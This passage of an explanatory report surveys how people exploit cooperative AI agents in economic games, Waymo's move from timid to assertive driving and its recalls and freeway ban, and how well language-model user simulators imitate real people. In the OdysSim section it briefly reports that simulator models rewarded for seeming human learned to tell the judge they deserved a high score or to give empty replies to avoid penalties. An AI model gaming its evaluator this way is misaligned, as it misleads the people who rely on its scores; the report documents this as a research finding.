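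People seem most willing to take advantage of a machine once it has committed to cooperating, which would explain the difference between the two games. The second player in Trust already knows that the machine has cooperated, like a pedestrian who has watched a car stop. A player in chicken has to guess whether the machine will yield, and can lose a lot by guessing wrong.

### Japan and the United States

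Karpus, Shirai and colleagues had 600 people in Japan play the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, and compared them with the 604 Americans who had played the same games in the earlier experiments. In Japan, 66% of second players in Trust cooperated with a person and 56% with the AI, but the difference was not significant. In the prisoner's dilemma, 41% of players cooperated with a person and 42% with the AI. In the Trust game, the gap between cooperation with people and with AI was significantly smaller in Japan than in the United States.

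Japanese participants who had exploited the AI also felt guiltier about it than Americans who had. On a scale from 0 to 6, the Japanese rated their guilt at 2.5 on average and the Americans at 0.7. So algorithm exploitation varies between countries, and a fleet of cars that always yields might do well in one country and badly in another.

The paper's claim that exploitation is absent in Japan is slightly too strong. A difference of ten percentage points is not negligible, and the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Another study also suggests that people in Japan treat human and AI partners somewhat differently. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 people at the University of Osaka divided 100 points with either another participant or GPT-5.4. The players took turns making up to three offers in total, and delay reduced what each could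 earn. Opening offers averaged 41.7 points to a person and 38.2 to the AI. Equal splits made up 27 of the 130 opening offers to people and 9 of the 130 to the AI.

The 3.5-point difference is statistically clear but modest. The AI also did not always yield, since it turned down about 18% of the opening offers that gave it less than half.

### When someone else receives the machine's earnings

People may take advantage of machines in experiments because taking points from a program hurts nobody. If so, they might stop outside the laboratory, where they could hurt a car's passenger or a bargaining agent's client.

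The evidence only partly supports this. In half of the repeat experiments run by Karpus and colleagues, the AI earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it in the Trust game. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University Jaume I in Spain, had the artificial agent act on behalf of a human. When people expected cooperation, they were still more likely to exploit the agent than a human partner.

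In Osaka, a third group bargained with an AI whose earnings could become another participant's pay. Their opening offers averaged 38.3 points, almost the same as when the AI's points went to nobody. But they accepted 97.6% of the AI's offers of less than half, compared with 86.0% when nobody benefited. People seem to have considered the beneficiary when rejecting an offer would have cost that person money, but not when deciding how much to offer. Fu and colleagues told participants only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings and left them to work out that the same was true of others, so a clearer statement might have had more effect. Being able to see the beneficiary, such as a passenger through a car's windscreen, might also have more effect.

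People are sometimes more lenient with machines than with other people. Whitehead's *People act more rationally when they think they are dealing with AI* reports an experiment in which people were more willing to accept 10 cents out of a dollar from an AI than from a person. In Osaka, people accepted low offers from the AI and from other people about equally often. Plausibly, people care less about fairness when they deal with machines, so they share less with a machine but may also be less inclined to punish it.

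### What people expect of language models

People have more reason to exploit a machine if they expect it to cooperate. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, studied these expectations with a guessing game. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. A player who expects the others to pick about 50 should choose a lower number, one who expects them to reason the same way should go lower still, and repeating this reasoning leads to zero.

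The 72 students chose 29 on average when playing with other students and 23 when playing with ChatGPT and Claude (p = .004). The share choosing zero rose from 4% to 15%. Of the 11 students who chose zero with the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to zero, and four others expected them to cooperate by choosing zero so that everyone could share the prize.

The students were wrong about the models Barak and Costa-Gomes used, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, which both chose 50. The mistake did not hurt the students, because any number below 50 would have won, but a similar mistake could be dangerous for someone who steps in front of a vehicle believing it is clever enough to stop.

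The students always played with each other first, so some of the drop may come from practice. Excluding the one session that began with the matching human game, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer significant. Newer models reason far better than these did, so people's expectations may have changed since.

### Fair agents and generous agents

In ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma described above, an agent that always cooperates gives its partner 700 points for cooperating throughout and 1,000 for defecting throughout. If the agent instead cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move, cooperating throughout still earns the partner 700, but defecting throughout earns only 100 + 9 × 30 = 370. *Conditional cooperation* of this kind removes most of the reward for exploitation.

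The best evidence that holding something back helps with real people comes from *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), the experiment mentioned at the start in which people often broke their agreements with agents. The 1,152 participants played several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round and two exchanges of messages before each choice. Those paired with AI knew it. Each agent ran on a language model and had one of three characters. A *cooperative* agent tried to help its partner, a *selfish* one looked after itself, and a *fair* one balanced its own interest against the common one, giving its own slightly more weight.

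People cooperated with the fair agents about as much as with each other (p = 0.3). They cooperated significantly less with the cooperative agents, by about half a standard deviation, even though they rated these agents more trustworthy and likable than human partners. They cooperated least with the selfish agents. When asked what others in their group would do, people paired with cooperative agents were split between expecting others to cooperate in return and expecting them to take advantage. Those paired with fair agents mostly expected cooperation.

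Wang and colleagues point out that cooperation was highest with agents that occasionally broke a promise. This does not show that developers should build agents that break promises, because the fair agents also wrote different messages and reached agreements more often, and the experiment did not vary promise-breaking separately. The fair agents were not retaliating either, since each round brought a new partner. A more cautious conclusion is that people cooperate more with an agent that visibly has interests of its own, and an agent can make those clear while keeping its word. For example, it could say in advance that it will accept one late delivery but not a second.

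Some theoretical work supports generosity. *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (2024) models a population of human-like players who meet two kinds of AI. "Samaritan" AI, which helps everyone, led to more cooperation than AI that helped only the deserving, especially in societies that change slowly. The results with real people carry more weight than these simulations, but the simulations raise the possibility that generosity benefits a whole population in ways a short experiment would miss.

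Another possible remedy is to hide that an agent is a machine. According to Karpus and colleagues, earlier work found that algorithms could get people to cooperate in repeated games, but cooperation collapsed once people knew they were playing with a machine. They warn that disguise could backfire, because people who suspect any stranger might be a machine may start exploiting humans too.

### From money games to streets and offices

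Most of these experiments lasted one round, so they don't show whether people treat a machine worse as they learn how it behaves. The studies with repeated play disagree. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found no difference in cooperation with human and artificial partners in single games, but less cooperation with the artificial ones in repeated games, which is consistent with people learning to exploit them. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-5.2 and chatted with it between games or between rounds. Cooperation with the AI was high, so repetition alone doesn't make people exploit a machine, at least when they can talk to it.

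Fear should make pedestrians more careful than players in these games, because a misjudged step in front of a car can kill, while the worst result in the laboratory is to earn nothing. But people may learn faster on the street. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so a pedestrian who has seen one car stop has learned something about all of them. The car usually won't recognise that pedestrian tomorrow, so it can't copy their last move, and if it drives more aggressively in response, it does so towards someone else. Conditional cooperation therefore suits a fleet of cars poorly, and fixed rules about who goes first, enforced on cars and pedestrians alike, look more promising.

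In offices, the risk of exploitation depends largely on whom the agent works for. An assistant that follows its own user's instructions has no competing interest for that user to exploit, and the Stag Hunt result suggests that people cooperate well with machines when their interests agree. People can more easily exploit an agent that represents someone else, such as a purchasing agent that accepts every late delivery or a scheduling agent that always moves its owner's meetings. Because these parties meet again and keep records, the agent can respond to how it has been treated, so the experiments with fair agents are more relevant here than in traffic.

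Wang and colleagues cite research showing that human drivers deny driverless cars the right of way at junctions more often than they deny it to other drivers. To test the argument about learning, researchers would need to watch the same crossings for months after a driverless service begins, and record how often people step out in front of driverless and human-driven cars at the same speed and distance. If people learn to exploit the cars, the gap should widen over time, and more among residents than visitors. Researchers could also include self-driving cars with someone in the driver's seat, to find out whether people respond to the missing driver or to the way the car drives. They could also compare the same crossings before and after a software change, such as Waymo's move to more assertive driving.

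The researchers should also measure how long passengers are delayed, since many short stops may add up to less time than one long one. If the delay levels off at a few seconds per trip, a company could accept it and keep its cars stopping every time. If the delay keeps growing, the company and the city would have to choose between more assertive cars and stricter rules for pedestrians.

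## What driverless cars show about caution and assertiveness

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has made its cars more assertive. Its fleet has driven on public streets both before and after the change, so comparing the two periods is the best real-world test so far of whether caution around unpredictable people makes driving safer or mainly obstructs other road users.

### From polite to assertive

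Waymo's early cars gave way whenever there was any doubt. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, recalls that when a Waymo and another driver reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo would always let the other driver go first. People in a hurry liked this less. One regular passenger, who once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car, stopped taking Waymos downtown.

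Some driverless cars came to a complete stop in traffic. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority asked state regulators not to let Waymo run a citywide commercial service. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) summarises the authority's letter, which described emergency calls about driverless cars blocking traffic, in some cases for hours. The authority suspected it knew of only a fraction of the stops, because most reports came from late at night, when few people were around to notice them.

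Cruise, which then ran driverless taxis in the city, told Fortune (2023) that it had designed its cars to err on the side of caution when unsure of the safest path. Waymo also gave safety as the reason for its cars' stops. Activists exploited this caution that year by putting traffic cones on the cars' hoods to immobilise them.

By 2025, Waymo was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley. He said the company needed this to expand in San Francisco, where the streets are busy, and that cars become disruptive when they are too passive.

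A simple model shows why busy streets matter so much. Suppose a car has to cross a road where other cars pass at random, *m* seconds apart on average, and it goes only when it has a gap of at least *g* seconds. Its average wait is

*m* · (exp(*g*/*m*) − 1 − *g*/*m*)

| Average time between passing cars | Wait for a 4-second gap | Wait for a 6-second gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.9 s | 2.2 s |
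| 5 seconds | 2.1 s | 5.6 s |
| 2 seconds | 8.8 s | 32.2 s |

Waiting for a gap two seconds longer adds about one second to the wait on the quietest road and 23 seconds on the busiest, and it also delays everyone queuing behind the car. Real waits would be a little shorter than those in the model, because drivers sometimes slow down to let a car in. But if crossing takes three seconds, a car that accepts a four-second gap has only one second to spare, and an approaching driver may have to brake if anything delays the crossing.

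People soon noticed the new style. In September 2025, a driver watched two Waymos zigzag between lanes in a tunnel, and police in San Bruno pulled over a Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them. At a four-way stop, another Waymo set off alongside the car in the next lane instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. There was also a second-hand report that a Waymo slowed at an intersection without stopping, though Waymo says it designs its cars to come to a full stop.

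These anecdotes can't show how often such things happen. Bindley explained in an NPR interview, WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, that Waymo didn't set out to make its cars bend rules. Ludwick says they do because rules sometimes conflict. Drivers shouldn't cross a double yellow line, but they also shouldn't obstruct traffic, so a Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross the line, as a human driver would.

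### Stopping, then going too soon

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be about to cross. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall, in this case a software update, over a defect that could make its cars pass such buses. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the cars could do this "after initially slowing or stopping". The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, found that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. In November 2026, the agency began investigating whether the update was adequate.

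Another recall that month concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped.

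In both cases, the car could respond correctly at first and still set off too early. An officer's signal to stop remains in force when a truck blocks the view, and a bus with its lights flashing is a reason to wait even if no child is visible. A car that waits only while it can see the officer or a child will get both situations wrong. Waymo's software may or may not have made this mistake. Either fault could have happened without the change in driving style, since a very polite driver can also misjudge when a stop is over, but a car that moves off sooner has less time to correct the mistake.

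### Too timid and too bold in the same year

The more assertive cars still got stuck and held up other drivers, which is the freezing robot problem on public roads. When a power cut in December 2025 knocked out San Francisco's traffic signals, Waymos stopped in the road. They eventually finished their trips, and Waymo updated its software to handle dark signals better. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who spent 50 minutes behind two Waymos at an intersection before calling the police. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, mentions videos of Waymos stuck between railroad crossings. By August 2026 the company was expanding across 15 cities, and its cars kept meeting situations they had no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

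On freeways, the cars had the opposite fault. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026 because cars had driven into construction zones, and in June it reported more than a dozen such entries to the federal government. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past ramp closure signs. Freeway rides resumed later in the year, but the fixes did not prevent similar incidents. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a federal recall notice that lists at least eight between October 1 and November 6.

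On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get past highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that an officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to slow it down. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and banned them from the state's freeways.

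Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. The DMV will lift the ban once Waymo shows it has fixed the problem, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The recall for closed lanes covers all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles, and Waymo was still working on the remedy in late November.

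Eight entries into closed lanes without a collision are weak evidence that such entries are safe. If each entry had a 31% chance of ending in a collision, eight independent entries would still all end safely about 5% of the time. The result therefore rules out only a very high risk, and people work on foot in those lanes.

Waymo's fleet was therefore both too timid and too bold within twelve months. Returning the cars to their more cautious 2023 behaviour might have kept some out of construction zones, but it would have left more of them stranded at dark traffic signals. Both faults look more like failures to recognise what was going on than the wrong level of caution. Overtaking slow vehicles is normal on a freeway, so a driver who doesn't know what a traffic break is won't know to avoid overtaking during one.

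A planner that tracks how confident it is in its model would do better than one with a fixed style, but it would need a safe option when that confidence is low. The slow robots in the crowd experiments could simply stop, but a car that stops on a railroad crossing or in a fast lane creates a new danger. On a freeway, the cautious choice may be to slow down, follow the traffic and leave at the next exit.

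Another remedy is to give people and cars a shared convention instead of relying on the car to work out what people mean. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that let local emergency officials send companies an electronic order closing an area. The companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes. This won't help when an officer starts waving at traffic before anyone has sent an order.

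### Waymo's crash record

All this has to be weighed against Waymo's very good crash record. CarScoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* reports the company's analysis of 271 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco.

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% |
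| Any injury | 82% |
| Involving pedestrians | 93% |
| Involving cyclists | 86% |
| Involving motorcyclists | 82% |

Waymo estimates how many crashes comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance and subtracts its own. The estimate uses the crash rates of real drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, rather than a model of how a careful driver would have acted. The company's figure of 841 fewer injury crashes and the 82% reduction imply about 1,030 crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo, or 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles.

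CarScoops adds that the real gap is probably wider, because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes, while driverless fleets must report even minor ones. Correcting for this would raise the reduction from 82% to about 88%, unless Waymo's estimate already accounts for unreported crashes.

Waymo's safety record makes it very hard to argue that its cars are more dangerous overall than human drivers. But it doesn't follow that either assertiveness or caution made them safer, because the cars don't drink, text or fall asleep, and they would have that advantage with either driving style.

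### Before and after the change

The headline figures are cumulative, so they mix the polite years with the assertive ones. Two of them can be compared, though. When Bindley wrote in December 2025, Waymo's cars had driven about 100 million driverless miles, and the company put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at 91%. By June 2026 the figure was 95% over 271 million miles. If both figures use the same human crash rate, and the first covers the full 100 million miles, the rate over the later 171 million miles was

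(0.05 × 271 − 0.09 × 100) / 171 ≈ 0.027

of the human rate, which is a reduction of about 97%.

So serious crashes seem to have become rarer after the cars became more assertive. The new style probably didn't cause a large rise in them, but it could have had a smaller effect. Waymo updates its software regularly, and other improvements could have hidden any harm from the change. The company was also adding new streets and cities, and the earlier period includes the zigzagging Waymos of September 2025. Serious crashes are so rare that a handful more or fewer would change the result. A fair test would compare each version of the software on the same streets and include minor crashes, which are more common.

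Crash rates also don't include the incidents that led to the freeway ban, because the miles a Waymo drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone count as crash-free.

### Counting obstruction

Until 2026, nobody kept a full count of how often driverless cars got in the way. According to the Assembly's paper, cars stuck in the road had become common, but California's DMV knew of them only from social media and news reports. Companies must now report each *vehicle immobilisation*, including how long it lasted and whether the car was blocking an emergency vehicle or standing on rail tracks. The DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires commercial fleets to file these reports every quarter, with the first due by September 30, 2026.

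This will help, but it counts only the worst cases. A stop qualifies if the car can't continue and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. This leaves out a car that blocks a lane for five minutes and then carries on by itself, or one that lets everyone else go first at a four-way stop. The Assembly's paper uses the San Francisco power cut as an example of immobilisation, but also says those cars completed their trips, so some of their stops might not meet the definition.

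Driverless cars can also obstruct people by braking suddenly. Companies must report hard braking by cars they are testing, but not by cars already in commercial service. Police notices can document some cases of the opposite problem, driving too assertively. Since July 2026, officers in California have been able to issue a notice to the company when they see a driverless car break a traffic law.

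Without good figures on obstruction, the crash record shows only one side of the trade-off between safety and delay. If a company makes its cars more cautious, the statistics include the effect of any crashes prevented but leave out most of the added delay. That would normally favour caution, but the company hears directly from delayed passengers and loses money when they choose another taxi. Drivers stuck behind a Waymo have no such influence unless they call the police.

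### Whether assertive cars are easier to predict

Waymo argues that assertive driving helps other people as well as its passengers. Drivers expect a car to go when its turn comes. If it waits instead, they have to guess whether it is yielding, broken or about to move, and two of them may go at once. On this view, people learned to predict cars from human drivers, so a car that drives like a human is easier to predict.

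Some collision evidence supports this. In December 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise after complaints that its cars braked hard for no good reason and other vehicles rear-ended them. Cruise corrected the software through a recall. The Assembly's paper also cites research finding that 58% of driverless-car crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions.

The 58% figure is weaker evidence than the Cruise case. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes, 30 of them rear-end collisions. If driverless cars covering the same distance avoid 50 of the other 70 crashes but none of the rear-end collisions, the rear-end share doubles to 60% even though the number of rear-end collisions stays the same. To show that timid driving causes these crashes, researchers would need the number of rear-end collisions per mile, and ideally evidence that it fell after the cars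 began driving less timidly.

Critics reply that an assertive car saves its passengers time by leaving everyone else less room. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian quoted by Bindley, was in a crosswalk when a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had passed the front of it. "I was taken off guard," he said, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that assertive cars are more predictable. Another San Franciscan admitted to rolling through stop signs when it was safe, but didn't entirely trust a Waymo to judge when it was safe.

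The crash figures are evidence against the strongest version of this objection. Crashes involving pedestrians fell by 93%, more than injury crashes as a whole, so Waymo hasn't achieved its safety record by putting pedestrians at greater risk. But people can avoid a crash by jumping back or braking, and the lower crash rate is then credited to the car. The 93% figure also includes the years when the cars drove more politely.

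The two sides are partly talking about different behaviour. A Waymo that sets off when its turn comes at a four-way stop doesn't take anyone else's turn, and the old habit of waving others through probably did make it harder to predict. A Waymo that sets off out of turn, or pulls away while a pedestrian is barely clear of the bumper, saves perhaps a second or two by relying on someone else to behave as predicted. The passenger gains that time, but the pedestrian is the one who gets hurt if they turn back for a dropped phone. In those cases the earlier style was better, and Waymo could bring it back without making its cars wait at every junction.

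## Whether simulated people can stand in for real ones

Watching street crossings for months would show how people treat driverless cars, but few developers can wait that long. Testing an unfinished agent on the public can also hurt someone, so many developers would rather use programs that imitate people. If the imitation is good enough, such a program supplies the human model that self-play agents lack, and it can serve as a partner for practice, testing or both.

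In the 2019 kitchen study, tests with the human proxy overestimated how much training with a model that imitated human players would help an agent work with real people. But that proxy was built from a handful of recorded games per kitchen, and researchers have since built proxies from far more data.

### Hanabi partners built from recorded games

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, collected 101,096 two-player games of the card game Hanabi that people had played on a website. They trained clones, models that imitate the players, on these games. The clones were brittle, and pairs of them scored zero in 11% to 18% of games. The researchers then continued training by self-play, with a penalty for straying from the clone's behaviour. This produced two proxies that scored zero in at most 0.1% of games but were slightly worse at predicting people.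 Both proxies picked the exact move a person had made 63% of the time, which was three percentage points less often than the clone for one proxy and eight for the other. The person's move was among the proxies' four most likely moves 95% of the time.

Teams can access the proxies only through an online interface. A team registers its experiment in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games. If an agent could practise with the proxies, it would learn their particular habits, and a high score would be weak evidence of how well it plays with people. For training, Dizdarević and colleagues released only 1,858 of the two-player games. The table gives scores out of 25 for games with the two-player proxies.

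| Agent | Human games used in training | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a cloned human | 1,858 | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play with a penalty for straying from a clone | 1,858 | 12.76 | 15 |
| Plain self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 |
| Clone | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0 |

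A third mistake ends the game with a score of zero. Most of other-play's games go well, but many end this way, so its median score is high and its average is low. DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training in Hanabi, averaged 5.43, or 9.91 when given a description of the recorded players' conventions.

Off-belief learning's lead doesn't show that human data is unnecessary. An agent trained as a best response to a clone of the whole collection scored 22.59. It had an unfair advantage because its test partners were produced from the same recordings, but its score suggests that 1,858 games were too few.

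Nobody had tested the proxies in games with people, which Dizdarević and colleagues call the ultimate validation and leave to future work. Other studies with people offer some indirect support. Hu and colleagues' board game players did better with other-play than with self-play, and Siu and colleagues' participants rated off-belief agents above an other-play agent that had the best cross-play score. The methods rank in the same order with the proxies, so the proxies seem to capture something about people that cross-play misses. But they represent experienced players from one website who had all learned the same conventions, so they can't show how an agent would do with a beginner.

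### Language models as customers

Few tasks have 100,000 recorded games. To test agents that handle bookings or refunds, developers usually instruct a language model to play the customer.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared these simulators with people on 165 airline and retail tasks from a standard test, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. Altogether, 451 people and 31 language-model simulators played the customer, always with the same agent, based on GPT-5.2.

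Their User-Sim Index averages six scores from 0 to 100. Four compare how the simulator and people behave: their style, how they give out information, how they handle uncertainty and how they react when things go wrong. The fifth compares how often the agent succeeds, and the sixth compares how they rate the agent afterwards. For each behaviour, if *M* is the simulator's rate and *H* is the human rate, the likeness is

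100 · 2 · min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained polite phrases, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gave a likeness score of 48. Only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gave a likeness score of 7.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulators were too cooperative. A real customer might open by asking for help with a return, while a simulator would give a full name, email address, order number and date. When the agent made a mistake, people sometimes complained, but simulators tended to politely suggest another approach.

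This made the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, and most of the general-purpose simulators raised that rate, to as much as 77.8%. Four models built specially to imitate people lowered it, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to trouble following the task instructions. A simulator can therefore come close to the human success rate without being realistic, because unrealistic help and unrealistic confusion can cancel out.

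Success here means passing an automatic check of the final database, but the participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check. Simulated customers were no better as judges. When GPT-5.1 played the customer, it overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale. The human participants were also playing a role, so real customers with their own money at stake might differ even more from the simulators.

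Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded 82% to 84% of the time when Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer, and compares this with 63.6% when people did. The 63.6% matches the figure for the older GPT-5.2 agent, so some of the difference may come from a better agent.

Prompting a model to act more like a person has had limited success. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a persona based on their findings, some habits moved closer to human ones, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that simulated users of a search assistant wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. The researchers asked for terse messages and supplied real examples, but a classifier could still easily tell the simulated sessions from real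 ones.

Simulators also differ in how they handle disagreement, which matters for tests of whether an assistant gives in too easily. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compared simulated replies with what users actually said next in recorded conversations. When the assistant challenged the user's opinion, the main GPT simulator adjusted its level of pushback far less than real users did, and tended to repeat its request instead. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to real users, so a result from one simulator may not hold for another.

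### Whose behaviour the simulator matches

An average likeness score can hide large differences between groups. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play retail customers with an agent based on GPT-4o. They chose 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, which were based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. They then measured the gap between the agent's success with the simulator and with people, averaged across the levels. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34.

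| Group | Average gap from the simulator, in percentage points | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The agent's success rate did not differ significantly between countries, but it did between the two American dialects. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the difference was 19 percentage points, though that group included only 22 AAVE speakers.

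The levels ran from 0% to 100% in equal steps, so the simulated customer's average was 50% by design. On these tasks, that average was a fair estimate for one group of Americans and about ten points too optimistic for the other. A developer who tested only with the simulator would not discover that the agent served some customers worse.

Seshadri and colleagues also conclude that simulation makes the hardest tasks look too hard. The agent never succeeded on them with the simulator but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. Some of this gap probably arises because the researchers picked tasks that the agent had failed five times with the simulator. An agent that can solve a task one time in five will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time, so tasks picked this way will usually look easier on a new attempt, whoever plays the customer.

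The reasons for failure differed too. In a review of 45 failed conversations of each kind, the researchers blamed the agent alone for 49% of failures with simulated customers but only 24% with people, whose mistakes and misunderstandings caused most of the rest. A developer who relied on simulation might therefore spend time correcting the agent's actions when the agent more urgently needed to handle confused or incomplete requests.

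### Self-play under another name

A language model playing a customer has different instructions from the agent and may come from another company, but developers have usually trained both models to be helpful, clear and polite. An agent that practises with such a customer is therefore again practising with a partner much like itself. Their shared convention is a way of talking in which the customer gives all the details early, answers every question and stays patient.

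If this comparison with self-play is right, agents should do well with their training partner and worse with others. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports such a drop. Two small models were trained with simulated users who gave complete information, and their success rates fell by about 11 percentage points when the users left some of it out.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to act like a user. The other was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Other language models scored the conversations from 0 to 100.

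| Simulated user in the test | Original assistant | Trained with the role-playing model | Trained with the model of real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Model of real messages | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |

The assistant trained with the role-playing model did very well with that model but much less well with the model of real messages. The assistant trained with the model of real messages did well with both, although its training had not included the role-playing model.

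Then 283 people compared the assistants while writing blog posts, stories or personal statements. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the original 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance, although the training had raised its score with that same role-playing model by 20 points. They preferred the assistant trained with the model of real messages to the original 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing model 57.3% of the time.

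On a benchmark of real user requests, assistants trained with larger role-playing models did not do significantly better than those trained with smaller ones. Enlarging the model trained on real messages did help. The assistant trained with it won 75% of comparisons against the original, up from 68%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more typical of people.

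*UserRL*, which trains agents with role-playing language models, did produce gains that held up in tests with real people, according to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated training environments. Its tasks included using software tools and planning trips. By contrast, Suh and colleagues used a small assistant, and their participants only wrote prose, where success depends heavily on the person's taste. On the benchmark, the choice of simulator made no significant difference to mathematics and coding. So an agent can probably learn to do a task by training with an unrealistic simulated user, but it learns much less about how to work with people.

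### Simulators trained on human behaviour

The obvious response is to build simulators from human data, as the Hanabi researchers did. *OdysSim* (2026) describes a fairly small model trained on human conversations and then on 23 kinds of imitation task. On the customer-service tasks that were new to it, the model scored 93.2 for its reactions to the agent, close to the human score of 93.5.

However, rewarding a simulator for seeming human can introduce faults. During this training, some models learned to say within the conversation that it deserved a high score. Others gave short, empty replies such as "I'm fine", because the judge subtracted points for errors and such replies contained few. The researchers corrected both problems, but they had to know what to look for. They also warn that a good imitation of average behaviour may not fit any particular population, and that their data overrepresents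 English-language and Western sources.

Phan and colleagues trained their simulator, MIMESIS, partly on conversations in which people explained why they sent each message. They also rewarded it for showing 13 awkward habits found in those conversations, such as adding requirements after the work has begun or judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned. On a version of the User-Sim Index without the ratings, MIMESIS scored 80.2 and the OdysSim model 80.4, compared with 76.7 for GPT-5.5 and 91.8 for people.

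Agents trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5 points across nine unfamiliar simulators, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5. That is encouraging, but Phan and colleagues didn't test the agents with people. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, training with the role-playing model also raised the assistant's score with an unfamiliar simulator by 12 points, but people still didn't prefer the trained assistant to the original.

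A simulator built from recordings can also go out of date. The people in Suh and colleagues' data were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and people may write differently to a better assistant. Suh and colleagues' assistant still did well with a second simulator trained on later conversations with other models, so this had not yet become a serious problem. But as training changes an agent more, the old recordings show less about how people would respond to it.

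### Screening with simulators, then testing with people

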